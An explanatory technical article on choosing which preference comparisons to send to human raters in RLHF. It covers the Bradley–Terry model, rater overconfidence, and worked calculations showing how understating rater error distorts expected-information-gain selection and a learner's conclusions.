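# Choosing preference comparisons by expected information gain when human raters are overconfident

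## Preference comparisons, rater error and the meaning of overconfidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all large language models, on people's judgements instead of a hand-written measure of success. People called raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. An algorithm, the learner, fits a reward model to those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that RLHF uses pairs because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

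Labels cost money, and many comparisons provide little information about the reward. Some learners therefore send raters only the pairs with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. Calculating this gain requires an assumption about how often raters err. If they err more often than assumed, the estimate is wrong, and the learner may spend its budget on the wrong pairs. The assumption can be wrong when, for example, raters are more confident than their accuracy warrants.

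### From choices to a reward model

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With a rationality coefficient β, it gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the difference between them is the reward gap. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and when β is large, the rater almost always picks the better answer. For a reward gap of 1, the rater picks the worse answer 27% of the time at β = 1 and 5% of the time at β = 3.

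One way to derive the formula, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), is to assume that the rater perceives each answer's worth with random noise and picks whichever seems better at that moment. Noise from a Gumbel distribution gives the Bradley–Terry model, and other noise gives similar models. Errors are then most common when the two answers are close in worth. Raters also make lapses, which are errors unrelated to difficulty, such as a wrong click. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for lapses by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumed error rate never drops below 5%, however much better one answer is.

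To fit a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. For each recorded comparison, the formula turns the two rewards into a probability for the rater's choice. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability averaged over all comparisons. In the example with β = 1, choosing the answer with the higher reward gives a loss of 0.31, and choosing the other gives 1.31. With β = 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05. The lower the assumed error rate, the more strongly a surprising choice affects the reward model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes the limit as β goes to infinity, where each choice becomes a hard constraint and the learner discards every reward function that ranks the rejected answer higher. A single rater error can then eliminate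 the true reward function.

Adding the same constant to all rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices can reveal only differences between rewards. Doubling β while halving all rewards also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, nobody can estimate β from choices without a calibration reward, meaning a known reward to compare against. The standard model fixes β at 1, and a flexible network can then scale its rewards up or down to fit the errors in the data. The value of β matters separately once something else sets the scale of the rewards, such as a Bayesian learner's starting assumptions about how large rewards can be.

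### Doubt that labels remove and randomness that stays

A learner may have either of two reasons for predicting a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first of two answers. It may consider reward gaps of +1 and −1 equally likely, in which case a few labels from reliable raters would show which is correct. Or it may already know that the answers are equally good, in which case raters will keep splitting evenly and more labels will not change the prediction. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because more data can remove it, and the randomness that remains aleatoric.

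*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for attaching uncertainty estimates to reward models, uses entropy to split the total uncertainty about the next answer into two parts. One is the information that the answer carries about the reward, and the other is the randomness that would remain, on average, if the reward were known. The paper follows common practice in assuming that one fixed reward function underlies all the choices, so all of the irreducible randomness is in the raters' answers.

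The position of the dividing line depends on the assumed error rate. The learner that cannot tell a gap of +1 from a gap of −1 has 1 bit of total uncertainty about the next answer. An answer carries 0.72 bits about the reward if β is 3, so that raters err 5% of the time, but only 0.16 bits if β is 1 and they err 27% of the time. A learner that assumes the 5% rate when its raters err 27% of the time therefore expects about four and a half times as much information as an answer carries, because it treats some of the randomness in the raters' answers as uncertainty that a label would remove.

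### Calibration and overconfidence

Stated confidence is a rater's own report of how likely a choice is to be right, and a rater is well calibrated when these reports match how often the choices are right. For example, if a rater labels ten comparisons with 90% confidence in each and gets nine right, the rater is well calibrated on that set. If only seven are right, the rater is overconfident on it by 20 percentage points. Ten comparisons are too few to establish that a rater is generally overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated rater would get seven or fewer right by chance about 7% of the time.

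A rater's confidence can be well calibrated but uninformative. For example, a rater who reports 70% confidence on all ten comparisons and gets seven right is calibrated, but nobody can tell from the reports which three choices are wrong. For larger sets, researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. This average ignores the direction of each gap, so a high value can come from underconfidence or overconfidence.

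Many preference datasets record preference strength, a graded label such as "slightly better" or "much better", rather than the rater's confidence. These differ because a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a four-level scale whose lowest level, "negligibly better/ unsure", combines small differences with doubtful ones.

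Strength labels may also reflect raters' habits. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons through two labelling companies, using a six-point scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Labels from one company clustered near a clear preference for either answer, while labels from the other clustered near the middle. The researchers suspect that the first company trains its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also say that the second company's prompts, all in languages other than English, may have been easier and so produced answers of more similar quality.

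### Three things that go by the name of overconfidence

A rater is overconfident when stated confidence exceeds accuracy, as in the ten-item example. Researchers can measure this without any learner being present.

A learner is overconfident about its raters when it assumes they make errors less often than they do, because β is too high or because the model leaves out lapses. This can happen even if the raters never state their confidence, or state it accurately. They might report 70% confidence and be right 70% of the time, while the formula assumes they are right 95% of the time. This mismatch between assumed and true error rates is what directly corrupts a forecast of information gain.

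A reward model can also be overconfident in its own predictions, giving preference probabilities that are more extreme than the frequencies with which people actually choose. In the tests in *RewardUQ*, smaller models were slightly overconfident on the pairs where they gave a firm prediction, although their expected calibration error stayed below 0.1. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence. The size of the problem varies a good deal with the method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on the RewardBench test set of 26.7% for a baseline model and 5.2% for the best version of its own model.

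Excessive certainty of this kind can come from how developers prepare the labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) merged quality scores across raters and trained one reward model to predict the merged scores, which no longer showed where raters had disagreed. The model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart on pairs where some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

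One of these conditions can cause another. A rater's overconfidence can lower the learner's assumed error rate, and a learner that assumes too low an error rate will produce an overconfident reward model. But each condition also occurs alone, so a measurement of one is not evidence of another.

### How a rater's confidence reaches the learner

Developers most commonly keep only the chosen and rejected answers, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so the learner receives no information about the rater's confidence. A confident rater and a hesitant one who make the same choices therefore produce the same data. Meta used preference strength for Llama 2 but later dropped it because the improvements diminished once the dataset had grown, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

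Other developers build confidence or strength into the training loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways of doing so:

- A margin subtracts a number from the reward gap before the loss is computed. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four levels of strength. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the loss is 2.13 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart.
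- A scaled loss multiplies the penalty by 3, 2 or 1, which has the same effect as counting an emphatic label three times.
- A soft label replaces the certain "A won" with a target probability, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65.

The effect of miscalibration is easiest to see with soft labels. With β = 1, a target of 0.95 for the strongest label fits best at a reward gap of 2.94. If choices with that label are right only 80% of the time, the gap should be 1.39, less than half as large. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose numbers like this target by hand, with no model of how people pick a label. Their alternative learns the boundaries between strength levels from the data. This removes the guesswork about the average rater but still uses the same boundaries for everyone. *PEBS* (2026) argues that pooling raters who use a rating scale differently confuses their rating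 habits with the reward.

Strength labels carry information. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of the held-out helpfulness choices that raters had marked "significantly better", against 54.7% of those at the lowest strength level. Emphatic choices are therefore easier to predict, but this result does not show that 0.95 is the right target for them.

A soft label can be the share of votes that an answer receives from several raters, as in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). Raters don't have to report their own confidence, so an individual's miscalibration doesn't affect the label. However, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that most existing datasets have too few raters per pair to estimate a probability reliably, and uses a language model to produce labels at scale.

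A designer can also use raters' confidence to set the error rate that the model assumes. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a separate β, and some researchers let β vary with the type of question as well. If the designer sets these values from what raters report about themselves, the rater in the ten-item example enters the model with an error rate of 10% instead of 30%. One choice by this rater then moves the learner from even odds to 9 to 1, where 7 to 3 would be justified. If the learner selects its own questions, the assumed error rate also affects which pairs it sends out next.

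The remaining option is for developers to filter the labels they keep. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each rater, the team set a confidence threshold above which they expected labels to agree with the researchers' own judgement 80% of the time. They kept only labels above this threshold when choosing among finished reward models. Setting it separately for each rater guards against personal habit, since a rater who is always emphatic gets a higher threshold. Applying the same filter to the training data made the reward models less accurate, because low-confidence labels were still useful for training, though less so than the others.

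Filters can also use the strength of raters' preferences. For each comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest in strength, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. An exaggerated label can therefore be discarded or cause the whole comparison to be dropped.

Even when an interface records only choices, those choices may partly reflect how confident the rater is. Christiano and colleagues gave raters a button for "equally good", which produced a soft label of one half, and another for "cannot compare", which removed the pair. A rater who is too confident to press either button records a definite preference where there would otherwise be a half label or no pair.

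Miscalibrated confidence does direct harm only if the learner uses it, whether in the loss, in the assumed error rate or in a filter. Recording only the raters' choices prevents this, but designers can still misjudge the error rate themselves. If they see raters answer quickly and firmly, they may conclude that the raters seldom err, set β high and leave lapses out of the model. The learner then uses the same mistaken error rate as if it had relied on the raters' confidence.

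### What counts as a correct preference

An error rate only makes sense if there is a right answer, and many preferences have none. One prompt in the data that Zhang and colleagues examined is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other 53, and raters disagreed about which was better, though none of them had made a mistake. Raters disagreed on the winner in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. Factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. The Bradley–Terry model treats all such disagreement as noise.

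Researchers who want to measure accuracy have to choose a stand-in for correctness. The most lenient is the rater's own choice when shown the same pair again. This catches slips but not a consistent prejudice, and a rater's standards may also shift between the two occasions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that scores drifted as raters grew used to the changing output of the model in training. The later summarisation project watched for such drift by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and found little.

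A second possible standard is agreement with other raters. In Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. This standard makes a person with minority tastes look unreliable and cannot detect a bias that all raters share.

Experts are an imperfect standard for judging raters because they also disagree with each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. If a rater reports 90% confidence but matches an expert 77% of the time, the expert's errors may therefore explain part of the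 gap.

The strictest test of raters is whether their choices match checkable facts, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or a program runs. This test covers only part of what people ask language models to do. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to judge without outside help. Raters who do this can fail the factual test while passing every other, since they can choose false answers consistently over time and in agreement with their colleagues.

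The same rater can therefore be well calibrated by one standard and overconfident by another. A rater who reports 90% confidence, repeats nine choices out of ten and agrees with colleagues on seven out of ten is well calibrated about their own taste but overconfident by 20 percentage points about their colleagues' taste. The right figure to use depends on the reward the learner is meant to estimate. If the target is the pool's overall preference, the error rate should include honest disagreement, even though no one has made a mistake. If the target is factual accuracy, a bias shared by the whole pool matters more, and no positive β can represent it, because the formula always gives the better answer more than half of the votes. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the learner's model matches how the answers actually arise.

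## How selection rules decide which comparison to ask

In each round, a learner that chooses its own comparisons scores the pairs of answers in an unlabelled pool, sends the highest-scoring pairs to raters, and refits the reward model to all the labels so far. The pool is usually far larger than the number of pairs that will be labelled. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, drew 500 prompts with ten answers each in every round, which makes 22,500 possible pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. Planning the best sequence of questions in advance is computationally intractable, so learners choose greedily, as if each question or batch were the last. Selection rules differ in how they compute the score and in how much the score depends on the assumed error rate.

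One small example can illustrate all the selection rules. Suppose the learner has narrowed the reward down to two equally likely candidate functions, one that rewards short answers and one that rewards long answers to the same degree. It can ask raters about a tied pair, in which both answers have the same length, or a divisive pair, in which one answer is much shorter. Both candidates predict that raters will split 50/50 on the tied pair. On the divisive pair, the candidate that rewards short answers predicts a 90% chance that a rater will choose the shorter answer, and the other candidate predicts 10%. Only a label on the divisive pair can therefore help the learner find out which candidate is right.

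### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling picks the comparison whose outcome is hardest to predict. Its score is the entropy of the predicted answer,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first answer, averaged over the reward functions that the learner still considers possible. The entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and peaks at 1 bit when p is one half. In the tied pair, p is 0.5 under either candidate. In the divisive pair, p is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is also 0.5. Both pairs score 1 bit, so the rule offers no reason to send the useful pair rather than the useless one.

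Uncertainty sampling still has defenders. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a new version based on the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative. If the learner keeps only a single reward function, uncertainty sampling selects the pair with the smallest reward gap, because the Bradley–Terry model gives 50% only at a gap of zero. This choice doesn't depend on the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies every gap by the same number, so a wrong β can't change which pair is selected. But the rule sends raters the pairs on which, by the same model, they err most.

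### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) follows Christiano and colleagues in scoring each comparison by how much the models disagree. If a fraction p of them rank the first answer higher, the score is p(1 − p), the variance of their rankings. The maximum score is 0.25, when the models are evenly split.

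If we treat the two candidates as an ensemble, the divisive pair has a disagreement score of 0.25. The tied pair scores 0, because neither candidate ranks the first answer higher. Selecting by disagreement therefore avoids the tied pair, which uncertainty sampling can choose.

Ensemble disagreement can give a near-tie a high score even when a label would tell the learner almost nothing. For example, if two answers differ only slightly in length, one ensemble member might predict that the rater will choose the shorter answer with 55% probability, while the other predicts 45%. The vote splits and the score is 0.25, because a vote records only which answer each member ranks higher, not by how much. The formula for the score contains no error rate, though the error rate that the learner assumed in training has already shaped the members. This crude rule can still work well in practice. In the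 simulated control tasks that Shin and colleagues used, it outperformed the alternatives, including information gain.

### Volume removal

Volume removal comes from robotics, where people compare two robot movements instead of two written answers. If a rater never errs, each answer rules out the reward functions that contradict it, and the best question halves the remaining set whichever way the rater answers. If all reward functions are also equally likely at the start, this rule is sound, because shrinking the set is the same as reducing the entropy of the learner's beliefs. Real raters do err, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that methods that cut away reward functions are highly vulnerable to false labels unless their designers build in some robustness.

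Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a version that allows for noise. An answer multiplies the weight of each reward function by the probability which that function gave to the answer. The volume removed is the total weight lost before the learner rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner chooses the pair that maximizes

min { E[1 − P(A | r)], E[1 − P(B | r)] }

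where r is a reward function and E averages over the learner's current beliefs. Taking the smaller of the two terms guards against an unhelpful answer. With only two options the terms always add up to 1, so the smaller is largest when each equals one half. For pairs, then, volume removal ranks comparisons just as uncertainty sampling does.

In the example, a label on either pair removes half of the volume, but only a label on the divisive pair teaches the learner anything. Each candidate starts with a weight of 0.5. A label on the tied pair reduces both weights to 0.25, and rescaling restores them to 0.5. If a rater picks the short answer in the divisive pair, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1.

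Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this failure is general. Showing a person identical options achieves the highest possible volume-removal score, although the answer carries no information. They also describe a milder and more realistic case, in which a household robot has to learn how fast it should reach for a plate and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal divides the range in half, so the robot asks whether the person would rather see 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. They argue that the method has worked in practice because the search for the best question is imperfect and tends to stop at a more informative one. Adding an "about equal" button stops identical options from scoring highest, but in their simulations learning was still faster with information gain.

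### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Statisticians who plan experiments have long used a rule that accounts for how much two options differ. It applies most directly to a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and a language-model reward has this form in its last layer. The network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which are the features, and the last layer multiplies them by weights w and adds the results. According to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the list has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. If x is the difference between the two answers' features, the reward gap is w·x, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model becomes ordinary logistic regression on x.

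The Fisher information measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from their true values. For one comparison, the log-probability of choosing the first answer is log p, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·x)). Its first derivative with respect to w is β(1 − p)x and its second is −β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Changing the sign and adding up over comparisons gives the information matrix

F = β² Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

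With many labels, the inverse of F approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of F, which minimizes the size of the region of plausible weights. Because the learner does not know the true p, it uses its current best model's prediction instead.

Two factors favour different kinds of pairs. The variance of the rater's choice, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when the learner is 90% sure of the outcome, so it favours close contests. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player. The term xxᵀ favours pairs of answers with very different features. The best pairs therefore differ in many respects but have similar rewards.

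Length is the only feature in the example, so we can measure differences in length relative to the divisive pair, whose difference is 1. With β = 1, the two candidates have weights of about +2.2 and −2.2, which average 0. A learner that uses only this average predicts p = 0.5 for all three pairs. The score x²p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the divisive pair, 0.002 for the near-tied pair and 0 for the tied pair.

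This rule requires an explicit error rate. With p fixed, tripling β multiplies the calculated information from a label by nine. If β is the same for every pair, the factor β² alone does not change the ranking of a fresh batch. However, p(1 − p) also depends on β, and the factor β² matters once the learner combines new labels with its prior. One variant omits both p(1 − p) and β and spreads the comparisons over the feature space. It requires no knowledge of rater error and would be the right design if raters gave numerical scores with the same noise everywhere.

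### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used information theory to compare experiments whose purpose is, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, simply to gain knowledge. His measure is the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs before the experiment, minus the entropy expected afterwards. For a reward r and a rater's answer y, it reads

EIG = H(r) − E[H(r | y)]

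David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) brought such measures to machine learning, where the "experiment" is the choice of the next training example. It derives three criteria, each for a different learning goal. All three assume a correct hypothesis space, which, according to the abstract, "may prove to be their main weakness". For a learner with human raters, the hypothesis space includes the formula for how often those raters err.

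Lindley's form is awkward to compute. The learner would have to work out its new beliefs for each possible answer to each candidate question, which for a pool of 22,500 pairs means 45,000 hypothetical updates. It would then need the entropy of a distribution over thousands of weights each time. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by using a symmetry. The EIG is the mutual information between the reward and the answer, and the information that an answer carries about the reward equals the information that the reward carries about the answer. They can therefore write it as

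EIG = H(y) − E[H(y | r)]

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, which is also the uncertainty-sampling score. The second term is the average entropy the answer would still have if the learner knew the reward. The learner can compute both from its current beliefs, and both concern a single binary answer. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it favours questions on which the possible reward functions make confident but conflicting predictions.

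For the tied pair, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit overall and still has 1 bit once the reward is known, so the EIG is 1 − 1 = 0. For the divisive pair, the answer's overall entropy is also 1 bit, but each candidate reward predicts the answer with 90% probability, which leaves 0.47 bits. The EIG is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Lindley's form gives the same result. The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which candidate is right, and after either answer it assigns 90% probability to one candidate and 10% to the other, an entropy of 0.47 bits.

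| Rule | Tied pair (50% and 50%) | Near-tied pair (55% and 45%) | Divisive pair (90% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble vote | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D-optimal score | 0 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| EIG | 0 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.53 bits |

D-optimal design and EIG agree in this table because the entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends only on the logarithm of its covariance determinant. When the learner's beliefs about the weights are roughly Gaussian, reducing their entropy is therefore equivalent to increasing the determinant of the information matrix.

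Uncertainty sampling keeps the first entropy and drops the second. It gives the same ranking as EIG when noise is the same everywhere, because the second entropy is then a constant. Statisticians proposed it for that case, under the name maximum entropy sampling. Choices between answers do not have constant noise under the Bradley–Terry model, because raters err more often as the gap between the answers narrows. Houlsby and colleagues tested these methods on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, and both maximum entropy sampling and committee voting did poorly. Maximum entropy sampling did as well as EIG on noise-free data and on several real datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that those real datasets contained little noise. Across their classification tests, EIG needed fewer labels on average than every other method to reach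 the same accuracy.

For preferences, Houlsby and colleagues replace the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley–Terry model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing the first item is then Φ(gap / (√2σ)), where the gap is the first item's reward minus the second's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then rescale the reward so that √2σ equals 1, which means the prior over rewards now sets the assumed rater error. A prior that lets rewards vary by ten units implies far more reliable raters than one that lets them vary by half a unit.

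Bıyık, Palan and colleagues show that, for a finite set of questions and ignoring sampling error, greedy selection by EIG gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best possible sequence if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. About three times as many are enough to guarantee 95%. They also give a stopping rule, which subtracts each question's cost from its EIG and stops when the result isn't positive for any question. This rule depends on the size of the EIG as well as the ranking, so a learner that overestimates the gain asks too many questions.

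Information about the reward is not always useful, however. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* points out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will later receive, so it can use labels on cases of little relevance. The paper proposes scoring a question by how much the answer would improve predictions on the inputs of interest. This score still requires a model of how labels arise.

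### Why EIG avoids questions that people cannot answer

Bıyık and colleagues interpret the two entropies in the EIG formula as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and the person's own uncertainty when answering. Volume removal scores questions only by the robot's uncertainty, so it readily selects questions to which the person has no clear answer. EIG subtracts the person's uncertainty, so identical options get the lowest possible score instead of the highest, as they do under volume removal.

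*Asking Easy Questions* compared the rules on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Questions chosen by EIG drew fewer wrong answers than those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions. People in the paper's user study also rated EIG's questions as easier. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same pattern of errors and links the early reduction to faster learning. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), whose software library *APReL* includes volume removal, disagreement and information gain, likewise say that volume removal often produces near-identical options.

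The learner, however, calculates the second entropy from its formula for rater error, without observing how hard the question is for a person. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes EIG as relying on a simulator that generates possible outcomes for each hypothesis, and here the assumed rater is that simulator. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method relies on a cognitive model of the person and can be no better than that model.

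The higher the β a learner assumes, the less EIG favors the divisive pair over the near-tied one. The near-tied pair has a reward gap of +0.2 under one candidate and −0.2 under the other, while the divisive pair has gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. With these rewards held fixed, EIG at β = 1 is 0.007 bits for the near-tied pair and 0.53 bits for the divisive pair, about 74 times as much. At β = 3 the values are 0.06 and 0.98 bits, a ratio of 16. At β = 30 they are 0.98 and 1.00 bits, so the learner has almost no reason to avoid the near-tie. As β approaches infinity, the second entropy falls to zero for every pair except an exact tie, and EIG becomes uncertainty sampling. Overestimating the raters' reliability therefore weakens the term that should keep the learner from asking questions they cannot answer.

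EIG steers away from hard questions only if the learner assumes that errors become more common as the two answers get closer in quality. Suppose the learner instead assumes that raters choose the worse answer 10% of the time, however close the two are. The second entropy is then 0.47 bits for every pair with any gap in quality, so EIG ranks those pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does. Assuming a constant rate of lapses has the same effect. At a very high β, Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers would lower the value of both the near-tied and the divisive pair to about 0.71 bits, so EIG would still rank them equally.

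### Estimating the gain for a neural reward model

A neural reward model normally gives one reward per answer, whereas EIG needs a distribution over reward functions. The usual solution is to obtain a sample of M reward models that all fit the labels reasonably well. For each candidate pair, model m supplies a probability p_m through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the learner computes

EIG ≈ H(mean of the p_m) − mean of the H(p_m)

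If five models predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, for instance, the mean prediction is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies of the five individual predictions average 0.77 bits, so the estimated gain is 0.20 bits. If all five models predicted 0.6, the estimated gain would be zero. An ensemble whose members are too similar will therefore underestimate the information a label could provide.

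The simplest source of such a sample is an ensemble. Shin and colleagues found that different random seeds produced sufficiently diverse models. Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes a single language model and trains several small networks, or heads, on the features it produces for the last token of an answer. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation of the heads' rewards. Dropout takes even less compute, because the learner keeps one network and switches off a random set of its units for each prediction, so repeated predictions vary. Researchers dispute how well that variation represents real uncertainty.

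A Bayesian last layer keeps the features fixed and places a probability distribution over the final weights only. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, describes the standard Laplace approximation for logistic models of this kind. The learner finds the best-fitting weights and puts a Gaussian around them, whose inverse covariance is the Fisher information from past labels plus a term for the starting beliefs. From this Gaussian it can draw as many sets of weights as it likes and apply the sampling formula, or it can use a shortcut from D-optimal design:

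EIG ≈ ½ log₂(1 + β²p(1 − p)v)

Here v is the learner's current variance for the reward gap of the pair. At β = 1 and p = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.5 bits for v = 4 and 0.007 bits for v = 0.04. It fails when v is large. Above v = 12 it gives more than 1 bit, which is the most information a choice between two answers can provide. At β = 3, it exceeds that limit once v is above 1.3.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, seek a compromise between modeling uncertainty in only the last layer and modeling it in the whole network. They project all of the network's weights onto a much smaller set of directions and update a Gaussian over those directions after every answer, using an extended Kalman filter, a method also used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. On simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat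 four alternatives, including ensembles and dropout, in label efficiency and calibration, and it ran much faster. The designer has to set both the filter's measurement noise and the β in the Bradley–Terry formula beforehand.

In all of these methods, the assumed error rate affects the estimated gain in two ways, which can work in opposite directions. It determines how far past labels narrow the sample of reward models, and it determines the second entropy for the next question. A learner that assumes too few errors narrows the sample too far, which lowers its estimate of the remaining gain, but it also overestimates how much information an answer would give for a given amount of disagreement among its models.

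## What calculation predicts when rater error is understated

A learner uses its assumed error rate to score candidate questions by expected information gain (EIG) and to decide how much to update its beliefs after each answer. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model in active learning distorts both the choice of data and the conclusions drawn from them. Small worked examples can show the size of each distortion. Their figures are original calculations from Bayes' rule and the entropy formula, not measurements of real raters.

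### The same understatement on every question

Suppose a learner has two equally likely candidate reward functions, which favour different answers in every pair it can ask about. It assumes that raters err 5% of the time, but they err 25% of the time. When the candidates are equally likely, the expected information gain (EIG) from an answer is 1 bit minus the entropy of the error rate. The learner therefore calculates an EIG of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, but the
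 true value is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

Each answer multiplies the odds of the candidate it supports by (1 − e)/e, where e is the assumed error rate. This factor is 19 if the learner assumes an error rate of 5%, but it should be 3 if the true rate is 25%. Starting from even odds, two answers that agree give the learner odds of 19² = 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. The correct odds are only 3² = 9 to 1, or 90%.

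If the learner stops asking once it is 99% sure, it will often stop on the wrong candidate. Answers for opposite candidates cancel, so only one candidate's lead over the other matters. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 19, so the learner stops at a lead of two answers. When raters err 25% of the time, the wrong candidate reaches that lead first with probability 1/(1 + 3²) = 10%. The right candidate's average final lead is therefore 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 answers. Each question adds 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to that lead on average, so the learner asks an average of 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 questions.

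A correctly informed learner needs a lead of five, because a lead of four gives odds of only 81 to 1, or 98.8%. It asks about 9.9 questions and is wrong 0.4% of the time. The overconfident learner uses two thirds fewer labels but is wrong about 24 times as often.

When the number of answers is fixed, understating the error rate makes the learner too certain but doesn't change which candidate it picks, because the candidate with more answers in its favor comes out ahead under any assumed error rate below 50%. With five answers from these raters, that candidate is the right one 90% of the time. But after a three-to-two split, a learner that assumes a 5% error rate instead of the true 25% is 95% sure of its pick when it should be 75% sure.

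When all questions share one error rate, understating it does not change which question the learner asks first. EIG ranks the questions in the same order as uncertainty sampling, whatever the rate is. The understatement raises the score of questions that split the learner's beliefs evenly from 0.19 to 0.71 bits, but they still rank first.

Later questions can differ, because the learner's beliefs have moved too far. *Probabilistic bisection* is a simple example. It searches for a point on a line by asking whether the point lies to the left or right of the median of the learner's current beliefs. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) extends the method to answers of varying reliability. If every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the first question is at 0.5. After the answer "right", the second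 is at 0.74 for a learner that assumes 5% errors and at 0.67 for one that assumes 25%. If the first answer was wrong, the overconfident learner's second question is further from the target, and the learner assigns only 5% probability to the correct half.

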